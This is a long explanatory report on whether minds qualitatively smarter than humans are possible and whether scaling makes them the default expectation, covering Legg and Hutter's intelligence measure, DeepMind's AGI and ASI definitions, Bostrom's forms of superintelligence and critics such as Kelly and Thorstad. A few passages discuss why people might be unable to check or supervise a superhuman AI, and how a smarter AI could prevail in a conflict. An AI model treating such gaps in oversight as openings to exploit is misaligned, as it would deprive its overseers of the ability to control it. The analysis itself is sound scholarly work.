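# Whether qualitatively smarter-than-human intelligence is possible, and whether scaling makes it the default expectation

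## The question and the terms it needs

Qualitatively smarter-than-human intelligence would be the ability to do intellectual work that no human could do in any practical amount of time. People usually picture it by analogy with chimpanzees, which cannot follow a criminal trial or a geometry proof however much time they have. The first question is whether another mind could exceed ours as ours exceeds a chimpanzee's. Nobody has yet produced an agreed example, so the second question is what to expect before seeing one.

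In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) describes the analogy as the claim that future AI would be more competent and powerful than us, and that we would find its actions as inscrutable as chimpanzees find human science and politics. He thinks this picture is in many ways false, because much of the human lead comes from language and accumulated technology, which a lineage can develop from scratch only once. Others reply that the default assumption, meaning what we should expect until specific evidence points the other way, is that more cognitive resources (neurons or computing power, memory, learning data, better methods) will keep increasing ability past the human level. They argue that more resources have so far brought large differences in ability, and that nothing shows this stopping at the human level.

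### Four claims that need separate evidence

Writers on this subject often run four claims together:

- **Possible:** the laws of physics permit a mind far beyond the human one.
- **Buildable:** people, or machines that people make, could construct it.
- **Soon:** somebody will construct it within years or decades.
- **Dangerous:** its arrival would threaten us.

One can easily hold some of these claims without the rest. In a short essay, *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) held that machines can in principle process information at least as efficiently as biological nervous systems. He said that human-level AI might take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries, and that nobody was in a position to know. He called it an open question whether the result would be good or bad.

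Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, makes the separation more formal. He attaches two qualifiers to each premise of his argument for superintelligence. One is a timeframe, and his "before long" means within centuries. The other is "absent defeaters", where a defeater is a disaster, a lack of inclination or an act of prevention that stops people from using a capacity they have. In 2010 he would have been surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he gave it better than even odds before 2100. A reader today may want to make those dates much earlier, but that would not change the argument about possibility.

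His argument for human-level AI also shows the difference between "possible" and "buildable". He reasons that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system of parts that obey laws, and that people will eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Such an emulation would be an AI. The first premise is about what can exist, so one can accept it and still doubt the second, which is about what engineers can do.

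Critics have attacked both. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build artificial systems that use the same processes, since his argument doesn't require an ordinary computer. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block object that an emulation might behave like a person and still lack a mind. Chalmers measures intelligence here by behaviour alone, reasoning that a system with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had a mind.

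Even if the emulation argument succeeds, it shows only that machines could reach human-level intelligence, because a faithful copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the brain. Chalmers adds that human processing is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits. This is plausible, but it is a separate claim and needs its own support.

This report examines the claims that a qualitatively smarter-than-human mind is possible and that somebody could build one. Many arguments about catastrophic risk rest on these claims. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) states that when two agents of significantly different intelligence have conflicting goals in a shared environment, the more intelligent one typically succeeds. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* similarly points out that humans control the future of chimpanzees in a way that chimpanzees do not control ours. If ability instead levelled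 off a little above the best human, a hostile AI might still do terrible damage through speed or sheer numbers, but it would resemble a hostile state or a very large criminal firm, whose plans people could in principle follow. The stronger conclusion, that people would lose any serious conflict and might not understand how, requires a large gap in intelligence. It also requires a conflict, which evidence about intelligence cannot establish.

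### A measure of intelligence that is not about humans

Comparing the intelligence of two species, or of a person and a program, requires a notion of intelligence that applies to both. Chalmers concedes that his argument assumes such a notion exists. IQ cannot be that notion, because an IQ score only places a person relative to other people.

The best-known attempt at something more general comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they collected definitions by psychologists and others and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed this definition mathematically.

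In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, earning a reward only if it is correct. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an agent that notices and changes its guess will earn more than one that does not, so its reward reflects its ability to learn. Rewards also make it unnecessary to explain the task in words, much as food does for an animal trainer.

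The score of an agent is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

and the symbols mean the following.

- $\pi$ is the agent, understood as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or the probability of each action.
- $\mu$ is one environment. $E$ is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program can describe, chance events included, and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
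- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity. A trillion zeros in a row have a very short program ("print 0 a trillion times"), whereas a long random string usually has none much shorter than itself.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight that the environment gets. Every extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts for 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description for about one in a million.
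- $\sum$ adds up the weighted rewards over all the environments, and $\Upsilon$ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the total.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that people taking ordinary intelligence tests are expected to apply the same principle. If a test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, only 10 is counted as correct, even though a fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

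The measure ranks easy cases sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played superb chess, also scores low because it could do nothing else. A crude program that records which actions have brought reward after which observations scores higher than Deep Blue, since it picks up simple regularities in almost any environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent, has the maximum possible score by construction. It weighs every computable environment by its simplicity and its fit with what the agent has seen, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI or calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because no program can compute $K$ in general.

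The scale has a maximum that is defined without reference to humans. This makes the question clearer, but it supports only limited conclusions. Legg and Hutter do not say where people fall on the scale, and they even wonder whether humans would score very high compared with some learning algorithms, given how much of the brain serves the human senses. Nor does the existence of higher scores show that any physical system could score far above us.

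The weighting is the most contested part. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recognises the familiar idea of intelligence as good decision-making but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the formula. The formula also gives minute weights to the problems people care about most, such as curing a disease or running an economy, because they are not simple. Two agents that both master the simple environments could therefore have nearly the same $\Upsilon$ even if they differ enormously in what they can do to the world. The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher, although they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents.

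They left efficiency out of the definition. If a rat had human-level learning and problem-solving, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. Learning quickly from little data still raises the score, because the agent starts collecting reward earlier. Leaving efficiency out separates a mind's resources from what it achieves, so one can ask whether more resources bring more intelligence without the definition deciding the answer. The AI researcher François Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, which changes the question.

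### AGI and superintelligence

Nobody can compute a Legg-Hutter score for a real system, so working definitions compare machines with people instead. In *From AGI to ASI* (Google DeepMind, June 2026, since revised), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including both Legg and Hutter, keep the score in the background and say they do not mean it literally.

They use AGI, artificial general intelligence, for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Present models already exceed people in many respects and fall short in others, so they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things from the start. Google (2025) described AGI similarly, as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a much stricter definition, under which AGI must automate the vast majority of non-physical work at expert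 level, including projects that last months. Because definitions differ, people can disagree about whether AGI exists even when they agree on the facts.

Genewein and colleagues define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a general system with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. This excludes systems that excel at only one thing, such as AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They require an ASI to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. Even at the low end, that is some 200,000 years of expert labour, about what an entire specialised research field or a large corporation could put in.

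The ASI definition fixes people's tools at 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve, so the standard for "better than humans" would otherwise keep rising. In the extreme case, humans could match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI and then asking it. The definition uses a large group of people because a single AI system may run as millions of copies at once, and a comparison with one person would leave it unclear whether an individual copy or all the copies together had done better. A system at expert level in every area, but no higher, falls between AGI and ASI on these definitions.

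Older definitions compare the machine with individuals. Bostrom defined superintelligence as a general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain, and he later divided it into forms that are faster, more numerous or better in quality. Chalmers required a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, and he did not count extra speed alone as extra intelligence. DeepMind's definition of ASI is more concrete than either, but a machine could meet it by running a vast number of fast, expert-level copies. Meeting it is therefore not quite the same as standing to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees, because no number of chimpanzees, given any amount of time, could do the work of one competent engineer.

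### Compute and scaling

Compute is the number of elementary calculations, mostly multiplications and additions, that go into training or running an AI system. A language model is essentially a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer has the model guess the next fragment of a text, measures how wrong the guess was, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next guess, repeating this over an enormous body of text. A model with more parameters needs more calculations for each guess, and more text means more guesses, so compute rises with both. Running the finished model also takes compute, and a developer can use more by letting the model work longer on a problem.

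A better training method reaches the same performance with fewer calculations, so researchers also use the term effective compute for the combined effect of better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They estimate that calculations per dollar grow only about 1.5-fold a year, so spending and better methods together must account for the remaining factor of nearly seven.

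Scaling means increasing a system's cognitive resources, with or without changing its design. In AI it usually means larger models, more data and more compute. The term also covers the growth of brains in a lineage of apes over a few million years, so evidence from both biology and machines bears on the question. But machines can scale in ways brains cannot. Developers can move an AI system to a faster computer, give it far more working memory, or copy it along with everything it has learned.

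More compute does not increase intelligence at any fixed rate. Running extra copies of a model may get more done, but it doesn't make each copy more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues warn that giving brute-force search more compute fails in virtually every domain beyond toy problems, including chess; the gains come from searching more cleverly. Researchers have devised algorithms that approximate AIXI and are guaranteed to improve as compute increases, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of compute for each equal gain in intelligence.

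## What "qualitatively smarter" means

A mind could be better than ours because it thinks faster, because it consists of many minds working together, or because its thinking is of a better kind. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls these speed, collective and quality superintelligence. The comparison with chimpanzees is about quality, which is the hardest of the three to define.

Greater speed is easy to picture. Bostrom's example is a brain emulation running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

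A collective superintelligence pools so many smaller intellects that the whole vastly outperforms any existing firm, university or scientific community across many fields. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. Large groups do well at work that people can split up and check piece by piece, such as building a spacecraft. They do worse when every part depends on every other, and Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce *In Search of Lost Time*.

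Bostrom defines a quality superintelligence as a system "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". Some readers complain that this definition is circular, and it is, because it doesn't explain what "qualitatively smarter" means. Bostrom concedes that the concept is murky and relies mostly on two comparisons. The first is with animals, whose minds the new mind would help us picture by exceeding ours in quality at least as much as ours exceeds an elephant's or a chimpanzee's. The second is with people who lack one specific talent. People with congenital amusia cannot recognise or hum a simple tune, though the rest of their thinking is normal. They have plenty of general brainpower but lack some specialised circuitry. Bostrom suggests that all humans may lack some useful talents, and that a machine could have them with no more computing power than a brain. That is a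 reasonable guess, but amusia shows only that a talent can be missing, not that all humans lack valuable ones.

Bostrom also holds that any of the three forms could in time invent the other two. Wilks (2019), in *Danger Ahead With AI*, finds this odd and asks why speed or quality would lead to the other if the two are independent. But Bostrom expects the fast mind to produce a better one by doing research, much as human researchers are trying to do now. Wilks's objection still applies if designing the better mind takes ideas that the fast mind cannot have, and whether there are such ideas depends on what "cannot" means.

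### Three stricter readings

A usable definition has to state what the lesser mind is unable to do. There are three obvious candidates.

- **Never:** the greater mind solves problems that the lesser one could not solve even with unlimited time and memory.
- **Not in practice:** the greater mind solves problems that the lesser one could not solve in any practical amount of time.
- **Concepts:** the greater mind holds concepts that the lesser one cannot hold.

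Almost nothing meets the "never" standard. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. It can compute anything that any step-by-step procedure can, according to the Church-Turing thesis, which nearly all computer scientists accept. A person with enough scrap paper can follow the same table by hand. Bostrom notes that a typical person with an IQ of 85 could learn to do this, and that somebody might conceivably train a gifted chimpanzee to do it too. If thinking is computation, no possible mind is smarter than that chimpanzee in the "never" sense. The physicist David Deutsch bases an optimistic case about human understanding partly on this kind of universality, but it is useless for comparing minds.

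Comparing minds by what they could compute in principle is useless because it ignores time. A 2-gigahertz processor goes through two billion cycles in a second. A person working through one cycle per second without sleeping would need 63 years to do the same. Somebody would also have to supply the rules for the person to follow. A person with no idea how to prove a theorem could try every possible string of symbols. But if the proof is 1,000 characters long and the alphabet has 50 symbols, there are about $10^{1699}$ strings to try, and the universe is less than $10^{18}$ seconds old.

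The "not in practice" reading accounts for limited time, but it can mistake speed for quality. An ordinary human mind running a million times faster would finish many tasks that no living person has time for, and we wouldn't want to call it qualitatively smarter. To separate the two, we can speed up the lesser mind as well. Bostrom thinks at least a millionfold speed-up is physically possible, so we can suppose a human has one. Any problems this human still can't make progress on reflect a difference in quality, while those the human can now solve reflect a difference in speed.

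On some problems, extra speed helps very little. If each extra step in a puzzle doubles the number of possibilities, a mind that searches a million times faster can look only 20 steps further, since $2^{20}$ is about a million. A better idea can make the search unnecessary. Suppose you cut two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard and try to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each lying across two neighbouring squares. Trial and error involves a huge number of arrangements, but the colours of the squares show that it can't be done. The two missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain, while every domino covers one of each. On a board with a million squares, trial and error would be hopeless at any speed, but the argument about colours would be just as short.

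The puzzle also shows why the "concepts" reading is appealing, since an idea separates the two solvers. But the slower solver can understand the idea as soon as somebody explains it. The minds would differ in kind only if the lesser one couldn't understand the idea even from a good teacher. This is hard to establish from outside, because a pupil who fails may only need a better explanation or another year. Two minds might also use quite different concepts and solve the same problems equally well. It seems best to treat missing concepts as one possible cause of a gap, and to measure the gap by what each mind can do.

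Arguments about catastrophic risk rely on the "not in practice" reading. Time in a conflict is limited, so people can lose to a plan they would have understood after ten thousand years of study. Showing that humans could in principle understand anything therefore does not refute these arguments. For the arguments to work, though, the gap has to cover the problems that decide conflicts, such as planning, engineering, persuasion and breaking into computers. It also has to be a gap between the machine and humanity as a whole, with all its institutions, libraries and computers, which is much harder to achieve than outwitting one person. Arguments that people could not supervise a superhuman AI need the further claim that people could not even *check* its work in practical time.

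### Testing the readings on cases

A chimpanzee and a human differ in kind on both the "not in practice" and the "concepts" readings, no matter how much the chimpanzee is sped up. This shows that differences in kind exist between real minds, but not that brains alone produce them, because people usually compare a human who has language and schooling with a chimpanzee that has neither. Bostrom argues that much of our ability depends on our genes, since people in small, isolated hunter-gatherer bands have it and intensively trained chimpanzees do not. But he admits in a note that such a band still benefits from the thinking of all its ancestors.

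Nobody knows whether a person of ordinary ability, given a thousand years of good health and a physics library from 1905, could discover general relativity. Bostrom presumes that, for all practical purposes, a typical person with an IQ of 85 could not develop the theory independently. He adds that a humanlike mind might go mad or fall into a rut over such a span, and that a brain of fixed size would eventually have to forget one thing for each new thing it learned. However, written notes would reduce the need to remember, and a thousand years is about 25 full careers of study. If the person would eventually succeed, Einstein was only faster, but if they never would, then two humans can already differ in kind, at least on that problem. The answer probably varies with the task, because extra time will get anyone through a long calculation but may never lead them to the idea that makes it worth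 doing.

In 1999, Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played a game against a crowd of weaker players. Microsoft let anyone with a web connection vote on the crowd's moves. Each side had a day for each move, and the game ran from 21 June to 22 October. Microsoft counted more than 50,000 voters over the 62 moves. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) gives a figure of about 5,000, presumably for a typical move. Kasparov won, which might suggest that no crowd of lesser minds can match a great one.

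The details of the game support a weaker claim. Marko and Haworth estimate that 90 to 95% of the voters saw only the recommendations of four young coaches. Most of the serious analysis came from the coaches and 10 to 20 regulars on a bulletin board. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old coach, pulled their work together. Most of the crowd added little, and Nielsen reports in *Kasparov versus the World* that 2.4% of the votes on one move were for illegal moves. Yet the organised team played superbly, with some help from computers. It surprised Kasparov with a new move on its tenth turn, and Nielsen considers the team arguably stronger than any player in history except Kasparov at his peak. Kasparov also had the advantage of being able to follow the team's discussion.

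The World also came close to a draw. Later analysis suggested that it could still have drawn on move 54 by moving its queen instead of a pawn. By then the voters had narrowly rejected the analysts' advice twice, once amid claims of ballot-stuffing. A few moves later an email failure delayed Krush's advice, and the voters chose a move that the analysts knew would lose quickly.

A gap in kind would have looked nothing like Kasparov's game against the World. The World's analysts understood what he was doing, sometimes surprised him, and needed slightly better luck and much better administration to close the gap. Chess also suits a team because different people can study different lines. The game is decent evidence that a few well-organised people can nearly match the best individual and that thousands of casual voters add almost nothing to them, but it provides very little evidence about minds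 beyond the human range.

The last case is a system that finds proofs people can check but had not found themselves, which AI systems have begun to do in mathematics. Checking a proof is often much easier than finding it, even when people do both. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that $2^{67}-1$ is 193,707,721 times 761,838,257,287. The search reportedly took him three years of Sundays, and anyone can confirm the answer by long multiplication, but we don't conclude from this that Cole had a superior kind of mind. An AI system may likewise find a proof that people missed because it is faster or more persistent. The proof would be evidence of a qualitative difference if an accelerated community of mathematicians would still have missed it, but we can rarely establish that from one proof.

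People can also check an answer without understanding why it works. Marko and Haworth report that after the World's mistake on move 54, Kasparov had a forced win, with checkmate 83 moves later. He did not find the route in his own analysis straight after the game. Computers find wins like this by working backwards from every possible checkmate and storing the results in a table. A player can follow any line in the table and confirm that it wins, but there may be no explanation for a move except that every alternative is worse. The table beats every human at this one task, but nobody would call it qualitatively smarter than us, so any sensible definition has to require breadth.

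Supervising a smarter mind is easier when it produces proofs, because people or simple programs can verify each step. Plans for running a company or winning a war usually can't be checked this way. Bostrom expects most problems that no number of people could solve to be like these plans, with many interdependent parts and no way to verify the steps separately.

### How a difference in amount becomes a difference in kind

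All this may suggest that a qualitative gap needs some special ingredient. It doesn't, because more of an ordinary resource can be enough.

Working memory, the information a mind can hold in view at once, is the clearest example. Bostrom puts the human limit at about four or five chunks. If a lamp has three switches and lights whenever an odd number of them are on, someone who can attend to only two switches at a time will find no pattern. For any positions of any two switches, the lamp is on half the time, because the outcome also depends on the third. Someone who can attend to all three can see the rule. Similarly, a mind that can attend to 49 switches will find no pattern in a lamp with fifty, so extra memory doesn't help with this problem until it is enough to cover every switch.

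Few real problems are that unforgiving, and people have ways around their limits. They can write down all eight settings of three switches and study the list, or treat several items as a single chunk, as chess players do with familiar groups of pieces. But 40 switches have more than a trillion settings, too many to list and study, so people would have to guess the form of the rule. Human limits show up long before that. Bostrom cites work by the psychologist Jacob Feldman in which the difficulty of learning a category defined by a logical rule grows in proportion to the length of the shortest formula for it. Even formulas with three or four terms are typically very hard. Bostrom suggests that a mind with a larger working memory might immediately see relationships that people can only work through by slow calculation. Nobody has observed this, but the lamp example shows how it could happen.

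Error rates can have a similar effect. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A mind that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 37% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about one in 38,000. An observer would say that one can do the task and the other can't, although they look much alike on any single step. If the weaker mind can notice and repair its mistakes, the gap shrinks a great deal, so the ability to check one's own work may matter as much as the error rate.

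### Whether "smarter" names anything

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. He points out that no one can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but is dim in other ways. He argues that artificial minds will be equally mixed because engineers always face trade-offs. A mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist, just as no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

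Kelly, who does not want to defend superintelligence, supports the earlier case against the "never" reading. He insists that all computers are equivalent only with unlimited memory and time, and that in the real world time makes a huge difference.

The idea that every strength has its price also has a mathematical form, the no-free-lunch theorem. David Wolpert and William Macready proved a version of it for search methods in 1997. For any two methods $a$ and $b$,

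$$\sum_{f} P(d \mid f, m, a) = \sum_{f} P(d \mid f, m, b).$$

Here $f$ is a problem, meaning a rule that gives every possible answer a score, and the sum runs over all such problems. $m$ is the number of different answers tried so far, $d$ is the list of their scores, and $P$ is the probability of getting that list. So across all possible problems, both methods produce any given list of scores equally often.

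Three coin tosses illustrate a related result about prediction. There are eight possible sequences. Any rule for predicting the third toss from the first two, however clever or stupid, is right on exactly four of them, because each opening pair is followed by heads in one sequence and tails in another.

If the theorem ruled out machines smarter than people, it would also rule out people being smarter than chimpanzees or doing better than random guessing. The theorem gives every conceivable problem the same weight, and nearly all of those problems have no pattern to find. The world we live in is full of patterns, such as objects persisting and similar causes tending to have similar effects, so a mind that is better at exploiting them does better in general. Legg and Hutter's measure accounts for this by giving simpler environments more weight.

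The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel offer a more careful version of Kelly's objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, but they deny that anyone can turn it into a single number without arbitrary choices. Anyone trying would have to divide mental tasks into types and weight each type, and for every way of doing this, another about as plausible would give a very different score. They call typical human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", meaning superhuman in some areas, subhuman in others, and sometimes capable of brilliant insights alongside blunders that hardly any human would make.

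Their best example is image recognition. Researchers can reliably make a program mislabel a picture by altering it in ways no human can detect. Later experiments indicated that the programs were responding consistently to features of the image that people cannot see, though critics had taken the errors as proof that the programs understood nothing. Humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody infers from this that we lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a bizarre mistake does not show that a system is unintelligent, and that a high IQ test score does not show that it has broad ability.

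All of this can be true without making "smarter" meaningless. Suppose we could list a hundred kinds of task that matter. A mind that does better than another on all hundred is ahead however we weight them. A mind that does much better on 97 and slightly worse on three is ahead unless almost all the weight falls on those three. Mathematicians call this a partial ordering, because it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. An adult clearly ranks above a toddler, but a parrot and an octopus may have no ranking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves make this kind of comparison when they grant that chess programs are narrower than humans by almost any plausible metric.

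Trade-offs between abilities don't rule out qualitatively smarter intelligence either. They apply when resources are fixed, and a mind with far more memory and computing power could be better than a smaller one at everything. It would also only have to beat humans, not every specialist. A specialised ability may be of little use for other problems, as squirrels' remarkable memory for acorns doesn't help them stop people from cutting down a wood. A smarter mind could also use specialised tools, as we use calculators.

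Kelly attacks Bostrom's single-axis graph, but Bostrom says in a note that he used one dimension only to keep the drawing simple. His critics have a better case about rates of growth. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) charges him with using "intelligence" in three senses: the ability to do most human cognitive tasks, a quantity measurable along a single dimension, and skill at planning and prediction. An equation for exponential growth needs the second of these. A commenter rightly replied that an AI could improve itself on several variables at once, but someone would then have to say which variables and how each one affects the others. The critique weakens forecasts of explosive growth more than it weakens the claim that a very large gap is possible.

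Two of the critics' points hold up. One is that ability will probably be uneven. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages over machines for as long as the two have different architectures, and they doubt that any AI will beat us at virtually every intellectual task. Different architectures are a good reason to expect uneven abilities, but a weaker reason to expect a machine's weakest abilities to stay below the human level, since its abilities could be uneven and still all exceed ours. In a conflict, it would matter which strengths people kept. If machines stayed bad at detecting lies, or at any physical work that they depended on, people could exploit that for a long time, whereas an advantage at recognising poodles would be less useful. Unevenness also means that an AI may never be simply "human-level", so anyone waiting for a machine that resembles a person before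 taking superhuman ability seriously could wait too long.

"Ten times smarter" has no clear meaning, unlike "ten times faster" or "ten times as much memory". *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit quicker than one. Nobody can say what ten times the *quality* would do, because there is no agreed unit to multiply. IQ only ranks people, so a score of 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 70. Likewise, the shape of an exponential curve of "intelligence" is meaningful only if the vertical axis shows something people can count, such as calculations per second or the length of the tasks a system completes.

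## The argument for expecting large differences by default

The case for expecting minds far beyond ours does not need a unit of intelligence. It needs pairs of minds in which one can plainly do far more than the other, and some idea of what produced the gap. In full, it has four premises:

1. Human intelligence is the work of a physical system, and that system took shape under limits that do not bind machines.
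2. Where we can observe it, more cognitive resources have brought large differences in ability.
3. Nothing known shows this ending at or just above the human level.
4. If an observed relation has no known reason to stop, we should expect it to hold some way beyond the observed range.

The conclusion is that minds far beyond ours are the default expectation.

The wording changes slightly at the end, and "far beyond" is a stronger claim than "some way beyond". An iron bar lengthens as you heat it from 20 to 200 degrees, and you would be right to expect it to be longer still at 250, but at 2,000 degrees it would have melted. Whether "some way" is far enough depends on what it would take to open a second gap like the one between chimpanzees and us. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. If size explains most of the gap, another small multiple might be enough, and machines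 could easily supply it. But if the gap came from culture or a one-off change in the brain's organisation, tripling the resources again might achieve very little.

Premise 1 therefore requires showing both that a machine can do what a brain does and that machines can have much more of whatever brains had too little of.

### Who holds which version

The idea dates back to at least 1951, when Alan Turing said that machine thinking, once started, would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early arguments).

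The best-known early version of this argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). The statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The argument starts by supposing that such a machine exists, so it doesn't show that one is possible, although people often cite it for that purpose.

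Chalmers argues that if people create human-level AI by an "extendible" method, meaning one they can easily improve, then improving the method will produce AI that is smarter than humans. Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible, because it creates human-level intelligence but can't easily be improved to create greater intelligence. Machine learning does seem to be extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Chalmers admits that human intelligence might be at a limit, or at a local peak with no easy path upwards, but he finds this implausible in advance.

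Chalmers's qualifier "absent defeaters" differs from "by default." A war or a ban would be a defeater, but a natural ceiling on intelligence would not, because it would make one of his premises false. "By default" describes what we expect given what we know, and we would drop that expectation if somebody found good evidence of a ceiling. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, took "absent defeaters" in a talk by Chalmers to mean the absence of anything that might get in the way. That reading would make the argument nearly empty, and the published paper rules it out for this reason. Pigliucci also complained that Chalmers refused to define his levels of AI, but the paper defines them by comparison with people.

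Bostrom makes a more vivid case for premise 3. He suggests that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", because we filled that niche by getting there first. If ability rises gradually in a lineage, and civilisation starts soon after some species becomes clever enough, that species will be only just clever enough. This is a good reason not to treat our own level as a natural stopping place, but weaker evidence of how much room there is above us, since a ceiling could lie just past the threshold by coincidence. The assumption that civilisation starts soon after is also questionable. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old and has farmed for only about 12,000 of those years, so something other than a lack of intelligence must have delayed civilisation.

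The AI researcher Richard Ngo's argument depends less on the abilities of a single mind. *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) describes three routes from AGI to superintelligence: many copies working together, AIs learning from one another as people do through culture, and AIs improving their own training. The first two would still be available even if people owe most of their success to culture, because machines could have culture too.

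The most confident version of this argument is *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. *The Problem* argues that once people automate a task, computers usually go on to do it far better and faster than humans. Within about a year, for example, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. MIRI concludes that AI is unlikely to stay at the level of the best human scientists for long. However, a program can practise Go against itself millions of times because the game has fixed rules and a clear winner, and nobody can practise running a country that way.

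Genewein and colleagues make a more careful claim. They doubt that AI will level off around the human level, at least if one counts what whole organisations of AIs can do together. Like their definition of ASI, this claim could be met by many copies working together, none of them qualitatively smarter than a person. Someone could therefore accept the DeepMind view and still reject the comparison with chimpanzees.

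### What the argument does not claim

None of the four premises mentions machines that improve themselves. Good and MIRI both expect such machines, and Chalmers identifies the key assumption this would require. His "proportionality thesis" is that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point, assuming intelligence can be measured on a scale where such numbers are meaningful. Chalmers also considers diminishing returns, where a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if this continued forever, the total gain would be only about 21%.

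In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues that forecasts of a rapid explosion rest on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth. He may well be right, but the default argument would still hold, because human engineers could do the scaling themselves over many decades. Progress that slow would give people far more time to prepare, so his objection matters a great deal for risk, but it doesn't affect whether smarter-than-human intelligence is possible.

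The argument also doesn't imply that a smarter mind would be all-powerful. Genewein and colleagues point out that any mind would be bound by the speed of light, and would have to wait for experiments on living organisms whenever it could not simulate them accurately. They add that we can rarely determine from such limits whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is achievable.

The argument also doesn't establish when an ultraintelligent machine will be built. I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He was wrong, which is a reason to distrust confident timetables, including short ones, but is very little evidence about whether such a machine can exist.

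### The limits on a human brain

Few scientists dispute that intelligence comes from a physical system. Chalmers thinks the most important remaining doubt is a strong form of dualism, in which nonphysical processes steer behaviour and might be impossible to copy. He sees little evidence for this but does not consider the matter entirely settled.

MIRI's favourite example of a limit on brain size is the birth canal, which can widen only so much before it interferes with walking upright, and so made larger brains harder to evolve. But it can't have been an absolute barrier. A newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult size, so most of the growth already happens after birth. Evolution could have postponed more of it, although this would have made infancy even longer and more helpless. Energy was another constraint. An adult brain uses about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of what the body uses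 at rest, and for most of our history people had to find or catch the food to supply it.

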